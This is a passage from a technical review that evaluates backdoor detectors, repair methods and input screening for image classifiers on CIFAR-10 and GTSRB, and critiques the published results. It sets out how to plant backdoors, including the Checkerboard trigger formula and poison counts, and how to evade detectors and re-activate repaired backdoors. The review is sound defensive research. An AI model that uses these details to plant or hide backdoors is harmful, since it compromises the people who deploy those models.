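BTI-DBF first finds the benign features, which the network uses to recognise ordinary objects. It learns a mask over an inner layer so that the network classifies clean images correctly using the selected features and badly using the rest. It then trains a generator to alter images so that the benign features stay the same and the others change. If the network has a backdoor, it should assign the target label to most of the altered images, because the trigger acts through features that ordinary recognition does not need.

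BTI-DBF reports whichever class the altered images receive most often as the backdoor's target. It therefore reports a target even when there is no backdoor, so Yang, Miller and Kesidis added a threshold. One version flags the network if the top class receives more than an equal share of the images, which is one-tenth on CIFAR-10. As written, this rule excludes almost nothing, since the largest of ten shares can't be smaller than one-tenth. It flagged every clean network on both datasets. A stricter version requires all the altered images to receive the same label. It still flagged clean networks in 60% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 100% on GTSRB, and the detection rate for patches on CIFAR-10 fell from 72% to 12%.

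If a detector flags every network as backdoored, a detection rate of 72% means only that it identifies the right class 72% of the time. This could help someone who already knows that a network has a backdoor, but it can't help a customer decide whether to trust a network.

### Looking for overconfidence instead of a trigger

MM-BD does without clean images and makes no assumption about the shape of the trigger. A network computes a score for each class before it chooses a label, and the margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. For each class t, MM-BD searches for any input z, however meaningless it looks, that makes this margin as large as possible:

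$$\max_z\ \Big[g_t(z) - \max_{k \neq t} g_k(z)\Big]$$

where g_k(z) is the score for class k. The method relies on the observation that networks overfit to triggers, so the target class of a backdoor should reach a much larger margin than the others.

MM-BD fits a distribution to the margins of all classes except the one with the largest margin. It then calculates the probability that the largest margin in a network with that many classes would be at least this large by chance, and flags the network if the probability is below 5%. Unlike the index in Neural Cleanse, this calculation accounts for the number of classes. In Yang, Miller and Kesidis's tests, the false alarm rate was 14% on CIFAR-10 and 24% on GTSRB, still above 5%.

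BAN, short for "backdoors activated by adversarial neuron noise", searches for small changes to the neurons' weights, rather than to the image, that increase the error on clean images as much as possible. In a backdoored network, such changes tend to activate the backdoor, so many clean images receive the target label. In a clean network, the errors should spread over more classes. BAN combines this test with a feature mask like the one in BTI-DBF, so it needs some clean images. Some clean networks may also favour one class when their weights are changed, which would cause false alarms.

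### Starting the search from a universal perturbation

Xu and colleagues observed that Neural Cleanse starts its search for a small trigger from a random pattern and hardly changes that pattern, mostly optimising the mask instead. Their detector, Universal Soldier for Backdoor detection (USB), also searches for a small trigger, but starts from a universal adversarial perturbation that sends images to the class being tested. A backdoored network should need a weaker perturbation for its target class than for the others, because the perturbation can exploit the backdoor.

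For each class, USB starts with an empty perturbation and goes through a few hundred clean images. It adds the current perturbation to each image, and if the network does not assign the image to the class being tested, USB computes the smallest extra change that would make it do so and adds that change to the shared perturbation. It stops when the perturbation works on about 60% of the images. It then splits the perturbation into a pattern and a mask and refines both for up to 500 steps, keeping the mask small and the altered image similar to the original. Finally, it looks for a class with an unusually small result. In one CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, the result for the target class had a size of 4.5, while the average for the other classes was 53.8.

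The main experiments cover 240 networks, 195 trained on CIFAR-10 and 45 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Xu and colleagues ran separate tests on GTSRB. The table below shows how many networks each detector flagged. TABOR is a variant of Neural Cleanse with extra constraints on the trigger.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0 of 65 | 1 of 65 | 0 of 65 |
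| CIFAR-10, patch (ResNet-18) | 93 of 100 | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware (VGG-16) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GTSRB, clean | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| GTSRB, patch | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

USB improves most clearly on input-aware triggers, where it also identified the right target every time. The three methods perform similarly on patch triggers, and USB did worst on GTSRB. Xu and colleagues attribute the GTSRB result to their limit of 300 clean images, which is only about seven per traffic sign. They claim that USB identified 157 of 160 backdoored networks, but the tables for the 240 networks add up to 171 of 175, though the success rate is about 98% either way.

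The networks in this study were unusually weak. The clean ResNet-18 networks reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the clean GTSRB networks reached 84%, compared with about 94% and 98% in BackdoorBench. Better-trained networks may have clearer features for each class, which could make the search easier or harder, so the comparison needs repeating on them.

### Removing what a class normally looks like

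The airplane that Neural Cleanse misidentified as a trigger suggests a weakness that these detectors share. Images can be easy to push into a class because of a backdoor or because the class has distinctive ordinary features. In December 2025, Yang, Miller and Kesidis proposed class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which suppresses a class's ordinary features while the detector searches. Only a backdoor's target class should then still produce a strong result.

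An invented example with a linear classifier shows how a class's own features can mislead a detector. Suppose the weights for "ship" have strength 5 along the features of ships. The weights for "bird", the attacker's target, have strength 3 along the features of birds and 3 along the trigger, which is perpendicular to those features. If a detector searches for the input of length 1 that gives the highest score, it gets 5 for "ship" and √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 for "bird", so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search excludes each class's own features, the highest score is 0 for "ship" and 3 for "bird".

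In a real network, CSO uses a few clean images of each class, normally ten. It first learns a mask v for the class that marks the features in the last convolutional layer that the network needs to recognise it. During the search, it adds a penalty whenever the features of a candidate input z resemble the masked features of real images from that class:

$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t} \max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(S(z),\ v_t \odot S(x)\big)\Big)$$

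Here D_t is the set of clean images of class t, S gives the features in that layer, and ⊙ is feature-by-feature multiplication. The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The penalty can go into the objective of Neural Cleanse, MM-BD or another detector that searches class by class.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis made the test hard by using the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well, which was 0.1% for the patch and 5% for the input-aware attack. The table shows the share of trials in which each detector flagged a clean network, followed by the share in which it both detected the attack and identified the target. The BTI-DBF row uses the looser decision rule.

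| Detector | CIFAR-10: false alarms | Patch | Input-aware | GTSRB: false alarms | Patch | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 48% | 54% | 34% | 54% | 12% | 42% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 72% | 32% | 100% | 18% | 12% |
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 90% | 44% | 38% | 72% | 10% |
| Neural Cleanse + CSO | 30% | 100% | 74% | 26% | 82% | 10% |
| MM-BD | 14% | 82% | 76% | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| MM-BD + CSO | 4% | 92% | 84% | 14% | 78% | 36% |

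CSO helps most when added to MM-BD, where it lowers false alarms and raises detection on both datasets. For Neural Cleanse, it improves detection on CIFAR-10 but does not reduce false alarms there. Each percentage comes from ten networks, so a difference of ten points may be due to a single network. MM-BD with CSO leads MM-BD alone in all six columns, which is more persuasive than a difference in any one column.

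Even a false alarm rate of 4% can be too high in practice. If ten of 1,000 downloaded networks had a patch backdoor, MM-BD with CSO, at its CIFAR-10 rates, would catch about nine of them but also flag about 40 clean networks.

The older methods did poorly partly because the poisoning rates were low. UNICORN's original paper reported 95% detection of patch backdoors at a 5% poisoning rate, and BTI-DBF's reported 100%. When Yang, Miller and Kesidis raised the rate for the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 to 10%, MM-BD reached 88% and MM-BD with CSO reached 96%. A detector's results should therefore include at least one poisoning rate near the lowest at which the attack works, since an attacker has no reason to poison more of the data.

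They also designed a harder attack for someone who can only poison data. In the plane-to-bird case, the attacker adds a patch to some plane images and relabels them "bird", then adds the same patch to images from other classes but keeps their correct labels. The network learns to respond to the patch mainly on planes, so no small mask turns every image into a "bird". With 50 relabelled and 50 correctly labelled images, Neural Cleanse's detection rate fell from 94% to 48%, and MM-BD with CSO fell from 96% to 70%. With 150 correctly labelled images, MM-BD with CSO detected only 46%. Tests using only all-to-one attacks would have missed this weakness.

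CSO can work with a small or imperfect reserve set. With five clean images per class it worked almost as well as with ten, and mislabelling 30% of the images lowered detection of the ordinary one-source patch attack from 96% to 90%. One image per class was too few, because false alarms rose to 30%.

### Checkerboard, a faint trigger these detectors miss

The Checkerboard attack, published in 2026 by Yang, Huang and colleagues, plants a backdoor with so little poison that several of these detectors find nothing unusual. In this clean-label attack, the attacker makes alternate pixels slightly brighter and darker in 20 of the target class's 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. For a pixel in row u and column v, with brightness between 0 and 1, the change is

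$$x'_{u,v} = x_{u,v} + \alpha\,(-1)^{u+v}, \qquad \alpha = 10/255$$

with the result clipped to the valid range. The attacker needs neither a surrogate model nor any training data to compute this pattern.

Yang, Huang and colleagues derive the pattern from the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. A trigger should stand out from this natural variation, so they look for the pattern whose neighbouring entries differ most. If each entry must lie between −1 and 1, the squared difference between two neighbours can't exceed 4. Only a checkerboard and its negative reach this maximum for every horizontal and vertical pair.

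The experiments show that a network does learn the pattern, which the derivation doesn't guarantee. The 20 poisoned images gave the 95.72% attack success rate mentioned earlier, while a clean network classified only 5.2% of images with the same trigger as the target class. A single poisoned image gave a rate of 74%. With 20 images of random noise at the same strength, the rate was 0.6%, so the attack depends on the particular pattern.

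Yang, Huang and colleagues gave BTI-DBF 5% clean data. The images it generated were spread almost evenly over the ten classes, so no class stood out as the target. MM-BD also missed the backdoor. The largest margin for the target class was 5.03, within the range of 4.73 to 5.96 for the other classes, and the p-value was 0.99, against a threshold of 0.05. With so few poisoned images, the network had apparently learned the trigger without becoming unusually confident about the target class.

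Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 0.96, less than half its threshold. The trigger is faint but covers the whole image, and the mask size is the sum of the mask's values over all pixels. On a mid-grey image, imitating the checkerboard takes a mask value of about 0.08 at each of the 1,024 pixels, for a total of about 80. That is larger than the average mask size of 52 that Xu and colleagues found for clean CIFAR-10 networks.

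Another recent detector, BARBIE, compares how strongly each class dominates in reconstructed inner features. In a test on 20 backdoored Checkerboard networks and 200 clean ones, it flagged 2% of the backdoored networks and 7.3% of the clean ones as backdoored.

The 19 defences in the Checkerboard study do not include CSO. Adding CSO to MM-BD might expose the target class, since the checkerboard looks nothing like the ordinary features of any class. But CSO's penalty can only remove competing features, so the combination would fail if the trigger itself contributes too little to the margin. Testing the combination on networks trained with 20, 100 and 500 poisoned images would show how many it needs to identify the target class.

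## Testing methods that repair a backdoored model

A repair method takes a trained network and a clean reserve set, and returns a network that should classify triggered images correctly. Most repairs include further training on clean images, so a test has to separate the method's own contribution from the effect of that training alone.

### Plain fine-tuning as the control

Fine-tuning on clean images can remove a backdoor. These images don't reinforce the link between the trigger and the target label, so weight updates for the ordinary task can gradually break it. But a network that already fits clean images makes only small errors on them, which barely change the weights. Whether fine-tuning works therefore depends heavily on the learning rate, which scales each update.

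Pham and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-18 networks for 50 epochs on 5% of the training images, at two learning rates. They also tested two other repair methods, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and FT-SAM, which are explained below. The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), at a 10% poisoning rate.

| | CIFAR-10, patch | GTSRB, patch | GTSRB, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
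| No repair | 91.54% / 99.64% | 96.62% / 99.99% | 96.71% / 99.97% |
| Fine-tuning, rate 0.005 | 90.17% / 14.08% | 97.30% / 93.31% | 97.19% / 52.74% |
| Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | 88.68% / 1.79% | 97.21% / 3.09% | 96.46% / 1.86% |
| NAD | 89.19% / 1.21% | 97.17% / 1.03% | 96.15% / 0.15% |
| FT-SAM | 90.25% / 2.50% | 97.36% / 0.20% | 95.44% / 7.12% |

On GTSRB, NAD beats fine-tuning by a wide margin at the lower rate, but by only about two percentage points at the higher rate. FT-SAM does worse than fine-tuning against the Blended attack on GTSRB, though it keeps more accuracy on CIFAR-10.

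The length of training probably matters too. In *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) also used a rate of 0.01, with twice as much clean data but only ten epochs. Fine-tuning all layers left the patch attack's ASR at 96.31% on CIFAR-10 and 22.11% on GTSRB, while NAD brought it below 1% on both. Fine-tuning only the last, fully connected layers had no effect on the patch attack on either dataset.

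A fair control therefore needs several learning rates and enough epochs. The tester should choose among these settings by clean accuracy, because a defender can't measure the ASR. For example, the tester could take the highest rate that stays within the agreed accuracy loss. A repair that doesn't beat this control adds work and complexity without any benefit.

Yang, Li and colleagues also showed that a small disturbance to the network can make fine-tuning work. Their method removes a skip connection, a path that carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. Against the patch on CIFAR-10, removing the connection in one critical layer cut the ASR to zero but reduced clean accuracy to 14.30%. Fine-tuning that layer without removing the connection kept accuracy at 91.82% but left the ASR at 96.73%. Doing both gave 89.08% accuracy and an ASR of 0.31%. Better-known repair methods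 disturb the network in other ways.

### Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation

Fine-Pruning, the method by Liu and colleagues described earlier, deletes the neurons that are least active on clean images, then fine-tunes the model. Pruning works if the backdoor uses separate neurons from those that respond to clean images. But a neuron that responds to both feathers and the trigger patch is active on clean images of birds, so Fine-Pruning keeps it and relies on fine-tuning to change its weights.

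NAD uses two copies of the backdoored network. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean images to make a teacher, then trains the other copy, the student, to classify clean images correctly while attending to the same parts of each image as the teacher. For an inner layer with channels F_c, the attention map is

$$A(F) = \sum_c |F_c|^2$$

which is large wherever many channels respond strongly. The student minimises

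$$\ell_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{A_l^{\text{teacher}}}{\|A_l^{\text{teacher}}\|} - \frac{A_l^{\text{student}}}{\|A_l^{\text{student}}\|} \right\|$$

where l runs over the chosen layers and β sets the weight of the imitation. Neither network sees the trigger during this process. The hope is that the student loses inner responses that the teacher has already weakened.

β is hard to set. Wu and colleagues found that a high value badly reduced clean accuracy, while a low one failed to stop the Blended attack. NAD can also damage a network that fine-tuning would have repaired. In one of Pham and colleagues' GTSRB tests, with triggers made by a generator, NAD cut the ASR to 0.01%, but clean accuracy fell from 96.17% to 57.43%. Fine-tuning at the lower rate cut the ASR to 0.15% and kept clean accuracy at 96.66%.

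### Three repairs that search for a worst case

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), I-BAU and FT-SAM each look for a change that makes the network fail on clean images, then adjust the network to withstand it. The change is to whole neurons in ANP, to the images in I-BAU, and to all the weights in FT-SAM.

ANP relies on the same effect as the detector BAN: small changes to the neurons of a backdoored network tend to produce the target label even without a trigger. It gives each of the n neurons a mask value between 0 and 1 and solves

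$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[\alpha L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here w and b are the neurons' weights and biases, L is the loss on the clean reserve set, and ⊙ scales each neuron by its own factor. The inner step searches for the changes δ and ξ that increase the loss most. With ε = 0.3, it can strengthen or weaken an unmasked neuron's weights by up to 30%. The outer step lowers the mask values of neurons that allow these increases, while the first term protects accuracy on clean images. ANP then deletes every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

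I-BAU searches for a single change δ that makes the network misclassify as many clean images as possible, which may resemble the trigger, and then trains the network to give the correct labels anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, n is now the number of clean images, and C limits the size of the change. The problem has two levels because the best δ depends on θ. Simple adversarial training would find δ, treat it as fixed and update θ. I-BAU also estimates how δ would shift as θ changes and includes this in the update. The correction would vanish if the inner search always found an exact, unconstrained maximum, but in practice the search stops early.

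FT-SAM, by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, replaces the ordinary optimiser in fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation. In its simplest form, this is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\ L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

For each batch of clean images, FT-SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This moves the network further than ordinary fine-tuning does. FT-SAM allows larger changes to larger weights because the neurons involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights. Pham and colleagues suggest that FT-SAM works by shrinking these weights.

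Published comparisons usually give every repair method 5% of the training images. The original papers claimed that ANP succeeded with only 1% of the training images and I-BAU with as few as 100 images. A random 5% of GTSRB contains only about ten images of each of the rarest signs, so testers should report the number of images per class.

### Reconstructing the trigger's effect inside the network

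*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, by Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, appeared in November 2025. A trigger-activated change is the difference that the trigger makes to a neuron's activation. A defender without the trigger can't measure this difference, so the method estimates it from clean images.

Let hᵢ be the latent representation of clean image i in the layer just before the final one, and let w_k be the final layer's weights for class k. For each class, the method finds the shortest vector s that, added to every clean representation, makes class k score at least as high as every other class:

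$$\min_s\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot(h_i + s) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } j \ne k \text{ and all } i$$

With 2,500 clean images and ten classes, this gives 22,500 conditions per class. For each rival class, only the hardest image to move matters, so nine conditions are enough. The problem is also convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor solution as Neural Cleanse can.

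The attacker's target class should need an unusually short vector. The method takes each class's vector length, subtracts the average over all classes, divides by the standard deviation, and flags the class if the resulting score is below −2. On CIFAR-10, the target classes scored −2.35 for a patch and −2.60 for Blended, and the lowest score in a clean network was −1.48. This gap is larger than it looks, because with ten classes no score can fall below −3. There was only one clean network per dataset, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the method raises false alarms.

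The method then fine-tunes the network to give the correct label both with and without the flagged class's vector s:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\operatorname{softmax}(W^\top(h+s)+b),\,y\big)$$

The table compares it with eight earlier repairs on ResNet-18, with 5% clean data and a 10% poisoning rate. CLP deletes channels whose weights could greatly amplify a change in the input. RNP and TSBD make the network unlearn clean images and use the effect on its neurons to decide what to prune. SAU trains the network to resist adversarial examples that stand in for triggered images, and FST pushes inner features away from their backdoored state. The accuracy columns are averages over five attacks: the two shown plus Input-aware, Trojan and LIRA.

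| Repair | CIFAR-10: ASR, patch | ASR, Blended | Clean accuracy | GTSRB: ASR, patch | ASR, Blended | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 99.91% | 93.8% | 100.00% | 99.50% | 94.3% |
| Fine-Pruning | 100.00% | 13.96% | 93.5% | 100.00% | 97.84% | 94.6% |
| CLP | 33.10% | 30.46% | 88.8% | 92.98% | 99.41% | 92.8% |
| ANP | 2.67% | 91.12% | 89.3% | 100.00% | 96.87% | 84.2% |
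| RNP | 6.90% | 89.07% | 93.6% | 2.96% | 83.75% | 87.6% |
| TSBD | 91.38% | 3.66% | 78.1% | 100.00% | 78.62% | 93.5% |
| FT-SAM | 2.78% | 4.50% | 92.9% | 100.00% | 60.78% | 94.4% |
| SAU | 1.29% | 0.84% | 89.7% | 0.00% | 0.40% | 92.4% |
| FST | 100.00% | 36.19% | 93.5% | 100.00% | 17.73% | 89.7% |
| Latent-change repair | 10.88% | 1.69% | 92.2% | 6.78% | 7.06% | 93.6% |

On GTSRB, SAU's average defence effectiveness rate over these five attacks is 98.6, against 97.9 for the new method, according to Iwahana and colleagues' own table, although they write that their method is well ahead. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM has the highest rate at 98.3, against 97.7 for the new method. SAU is also the safest choice against an attacker who can pick the trigger, since its worst ASR over the five attacks is 1.71% on CIFAR-10 and 0.40% on GTSRB. The new method's advantage over SAU is clean accuracy, which is 2.5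 points higher on CIFAR-10 and about one point higher on GTSRB.

Some of the baselines may be weaker here than their original versions. TSBD normally ends with fine-tuning that takes account of how active each neuron is. Iwahana and colleagues tried this, found that accuracy dropped sharply, and used ordinary fine-tuning instead. One of the resulting CIFAR-10 networks had 29.22% clean accuracy and an ASR of 91.38%, so the repair badly damaged the classifier and left the backdoor working. The TSBD row therefore does not test the published method, and the drop in accuracy may point to a problem in the setup.

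FT-SAM's result for the patch on GTSRB is also hard to explain. Its ASR is 100% here, but 0.20% in Pham and colleagues' study, which used the same type of network, poisoning rate and share of clean data. One difference is that Iwahana and colleagues used a picture of a sunflower as the patch, while Pham and colleagues used a 3-by-3 square of random colours. The nine repairs do not include plain fine-tuning, which would have shown whether the sunflower networks were unusually hard to repair or FT-SAM was poorly tuned.

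Several methods had different settings for each dataset. ANP's threshold was 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on GTSRB, RNP's was 0.7 and 0.95, and the new method's β was 0.5 and 2.0. Iwahana and colleagues explain that some GTSRB attacks, including the patch and Blended, kept working at lower values. A defender could not have discovered this without the trigger, so the GTSRB results are somewhat optimistic.

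More clean data did not always help either. Against the CIFAR-10 patch, the new method's ASR rose from 3.53% with 1% of the training images to 10.88% with 5% and 14.18% with 10%.

### Does a low ASR mean the backdoor is gone?

A repaired network may have lost the backdoor, or it may only have stopped responding to the exact trigger used in the test. Iwahana and colleagues found the second case when they used their vector s to choose neurons for pruning. On GTSRB, pruning cut the patch attack's ASR to 0.30%, but the ASR rose to 98.81% after they fine-tuned the pruned network to improve its accuracy. The fine-tuning used only clean images, so the pruned network must have kept most of what the backdoor needed.

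Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of a backdoor remains. They first find the neurons in each layer that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored network. They then compare how these neurons respond to triggered images in different networks, using a similarity score S that is 1 when the patterns of response match. Their backdoor existence coefficient averages over the N layers:

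$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_l(\text{repaired, backdoored}) - S_l(\text{clean, backdoored})}{1 - S_l(\text{clean, backdoored})}$$

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored network is 0.8 in the repaired network and 0.3 in a clean one, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. In a comparison of three attacks and three repairs, the coefficient stayed high even when the ASR was close to zero.

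This alone does not prove that the backdoor survives. The repaired network's early layers may still detect a patch that its later layers have learned to ignore. Zhu, Liang and Wu therefore also tested slightly altered versions of the original trigger. They report that these easily re-activated the backdoors, including when the attacker could only query the repaired network. Their experiments cover eight defences and include CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They present the results as a reason to design stronger defences.

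Re-activation tests need a clean network as a control, because a carefully computed change to an image can fool one too. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that their first altered triggers also worked on clean networks, so the triggers were partly ordinary adversarial examples. They added a penalty to reduce this effect and still re-activated backdoors in repaired CIFAR-10 networks by querying them.

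Min and colleagues' other test avoids the problem by leaving the trigger unchanged and measuring how quickly a repaired network relearns it. They repaired networks with ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF, a trigger-inversion method that can also repair. They then trained each network for five more epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of which carried the trigger. Networks repaired with any of the five methods quickly regained a high ASR. The average recovery was about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, while clean networks given the same training kept a low ASR. The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but not GTSRB.

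Exact purification, as Min and colleagues call it, was the one repair that lasted. The defender fine-tunes the network on images that carry the actual trigger and have their correct labels. In practice a defender doesn't have the trigger, but the result shows that a network that once had a backdoor can be repaired without remaining prone to relearning it.

To explain the difference, they mixed the weights of the repaired and backdoored networks in varying proportions:

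$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{repaired}} + t\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}}$$

As t rises from 0 to 1, the network moves back towards its backdoored state. Exact purification had moved the network further from the region where the backdoor works than the other repairs did, so a few epochs of retraining could not bring it back.

Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), is meant to move the network further from the backdoored weights without needing the real trigger. It approximates the trigger by trigger inversion, computes each update at a mixture of the repaired and backdoored weights, and applies that update to the repaired network. Since the backdoor still partly works in the mixture, the updates continue to counter it after the repaired network looks safe. Min and colleagues report that PAM kept the ASR low after retraining across various settings, with good clean accuracy. But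 it may fail against triggers that inversion can't recover.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) later included GTSRB in a test of its own repair method, IMS, and two others, FT-SAM and SAU. Each method received 100 clean images per class, and the attacker could then alter the trigger separately for each image with unlimited queries. IMS was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM and slightly more vulnerable than SAU. Its re-activated ASR reached at least 50% in half of the scenarios. The supply of clean images was also generous, since 100 is about half of all the images GTSRB has for each of its rarest signs.

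These studies started from ordinary backdoors. An attacker who controls training can also prepare a backdoor to survive repair, as Pham and colleagues showed.

### Checks to add after a repair

The first measure to add is robust accuracy, the share of triggered images classified correctly, because a repaired model can avoid the target label and still misclassify the image. In the re-activation test on GTSRB, SAU was better than IMS and FT-SAM at keeping altered triggers from producing the target label, but the three hardly differed in how many of those images they classified correctly. The tester should measure robust accuracy with the original trigger and, if the study includes re-activation, with the altered ones too. A clean network's accuracy on the same triggered images is the natural baseline, since a patch can hide part of the object.

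On GTSRB, the tester should also report accuracy for each class. With a reserve of 1% of the training images, about 392 in total and perhaps two from each of the rarest signs, the latent-change repair left an ASR of 0.00% for every attack, but clean accuracy fell to 71% for the patch and 68% for Blended. The target class was probably the rare 20 km/h sign, and accuracy on genuine 20 km/h signs would show whether the network had simply stopped outputting that label. The test set has only about 60 pictures of this sign, from perhaps two physical signs, so the tester should report this accuracy for each repaired network and not rely on one.

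The last check measures how fast the backdoor returns under further training, and it needs two separate runs. The first uses only clean images, as a customer adapting the network would, and should include learning rates other than the one used in the repair. The second follows Min and colleagues and adds a few triggered images labelled with the target class. Any network will eventually learn a backdoor from such data, so the tester should train a clean network and an exactly purified one in the same way and record the ASR of all three after every epoch. If the repaired network's ASR rises much faster than the clean network's, the repair has left part of the backdoor in place.

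The five epochs on 1,000 images in this check take about a tenth of the computation of one normal epoch on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, the tester should run the check with both a common target sign and a rare one. A random set of 1,000 images contains only about five genuine 20 km/h signs, so even ten triggered images would outnumber them, and a clean network might then learn the backdoor quickly too.

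## Testing detectors that screen inputs at inference

A customer who uses a network through an online service can't repair it, but can check each image before trusting the network's label. Most screening methods alter the image and measure the network's response, but they differ in which responses they treat as suspicious.

### Overlaying other images

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", mixes the incoming image with N clean images, one at a time, and runs the network on each mixture. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed it for triggers that work on any image. If a patch means "bird", a stamped plane mixed with a truck still carries the patch, and the network should still confidently answer "bird". If the plane has no patch, the mixture should leave the network unsure. STRIP measures this uncertainty by the average entropy of the predictions:

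$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} p_i(x_n)\log_2 p_i(x_n)$$

Here x_n is the nth mixture and p_i is the probability that the network gives to class i. STRIP flags the image if H falls below a threshold.

Suppose the defender mixes a clean image of a plane with three other images, and the network splits its probability 50–50, 60–40 and 80–20 between "airplane" and the other object. The entropies are 1, 0.97 and 0.72, so their average, H, is 0.90. For a plane stamped with the trigger, the network might give "bird" 99% and "airplane" 1% each time, so H is 0.08. In one of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a threshold of 0.28 rejected 1% of clean images. With that threshold, STRIP would flag only the stamped plane.

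The formula averages the uncertainty of the individual predictions without comparing their labels. If a network confidently predicted "frog" for one mixture and "truck" for the next, H would also be close to zero. Very confident networks could therefore cause false alarms on clean images.

STRIP, using 100 overlays and a 1% false alarm rate, missed none of 2,000 triggered images in each of Gao and colleagues' main tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. It also caught a translucent Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image, so it can detect large triggers. However, it relies on the trigger working on any background. A patch that works only on planes may fail once another object covers the plane, and an input-aware trigger no longer matches its image once another is laid over it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is ineffective against triggers that work on only some classes.

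### Brightening the image or adding a perturbation

SCALE-UP multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off anything above maximum brightness. Its score is the share of these five copies that keep the original label:

$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{n \in \{3,5,7,9,11\}} \mathbb{1}\big[f(n \cdot x) = f(x)\big]$$

If a clean image of a plane keeps its label in only one of its five copies, the one at n = 3, it scores 0.2. If a plane image stamped with the trigger is classified as "bird" in all five copies, it scores 1, and SCALE-UP flags it. The defender needs only the network's predicted labels to run SCALE-UP, but needs its probabilities to run STRIP.

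The score has only six possible values, so the threshold is coarse. If 8% of clean images keep their label in all five copies, the defender can't reduce the false alarm rate below 8% without accepting every image.

On CIFAR-10, *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUROC of 0.971 for its detector against a patch trigger, slightly below STRIP's 0.989. When the patch worked on only one source class, SCALE-UP stayed at 0.971 and STRIP fell to 0.617. For ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, SCALE-UP reached 0.945 and STRIP 0.498, which is no better than chance.

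SCALE-UP may miss weakly learned triggers because it relies on the network having learned the trigger strongly enough to outlast the object's own features. At a 0.4% poisoning rate, the patch succeeded on fewer than 70% of images. The AUROC was above 0.8 when all triggered images were counted and above 0.95 when only those that received the target label were counted. A study should state which group it counts, because a triggered image that is still classified correctly does no harm.

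Guo and colleagues warn that SCALE-UP may also fail on GTSRB. They suspect that networks fit this simpler dataset so closely that clean signs also keep their predicted labels. Their main experiments use CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, so a GTSRB test would fill a gap.

*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds a universal adversarial perturbation to each input image. The perturbation is computed from the network using 300 clean images. It should change the predicted label of a clean image, so the method flags any image whose label stays the same. This works only if the trigger is strong enough to outweigh the perturbation. With a translucent 4-by-4 square as the trigger, the method caught more than 99% of triggered images on both datasets, with false alarm rates of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on GTSRB.

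The false alarms on CIFAR-10 may come from clean images of the backdoor's target class. A perturbation computed from a backdoored network may exploit the backdoor and push most images into that class. Images that already belong to it would keep their label, so the method would flag them all. They make up exactly 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set. The false alarm rate was also about 9% on Fashion-MNIST, another dataset with ten equal classes. Reporting false alarms by class would show whether the method rejects nearly every clean image of the target class.

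### Moving the trigger

ShrinkPad relies on the trigger being sensitive to small changes. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found that moving a 3-by-3 patch by two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to below 50%. ShrinkPad therefore shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position inside a black border that restores the original size.

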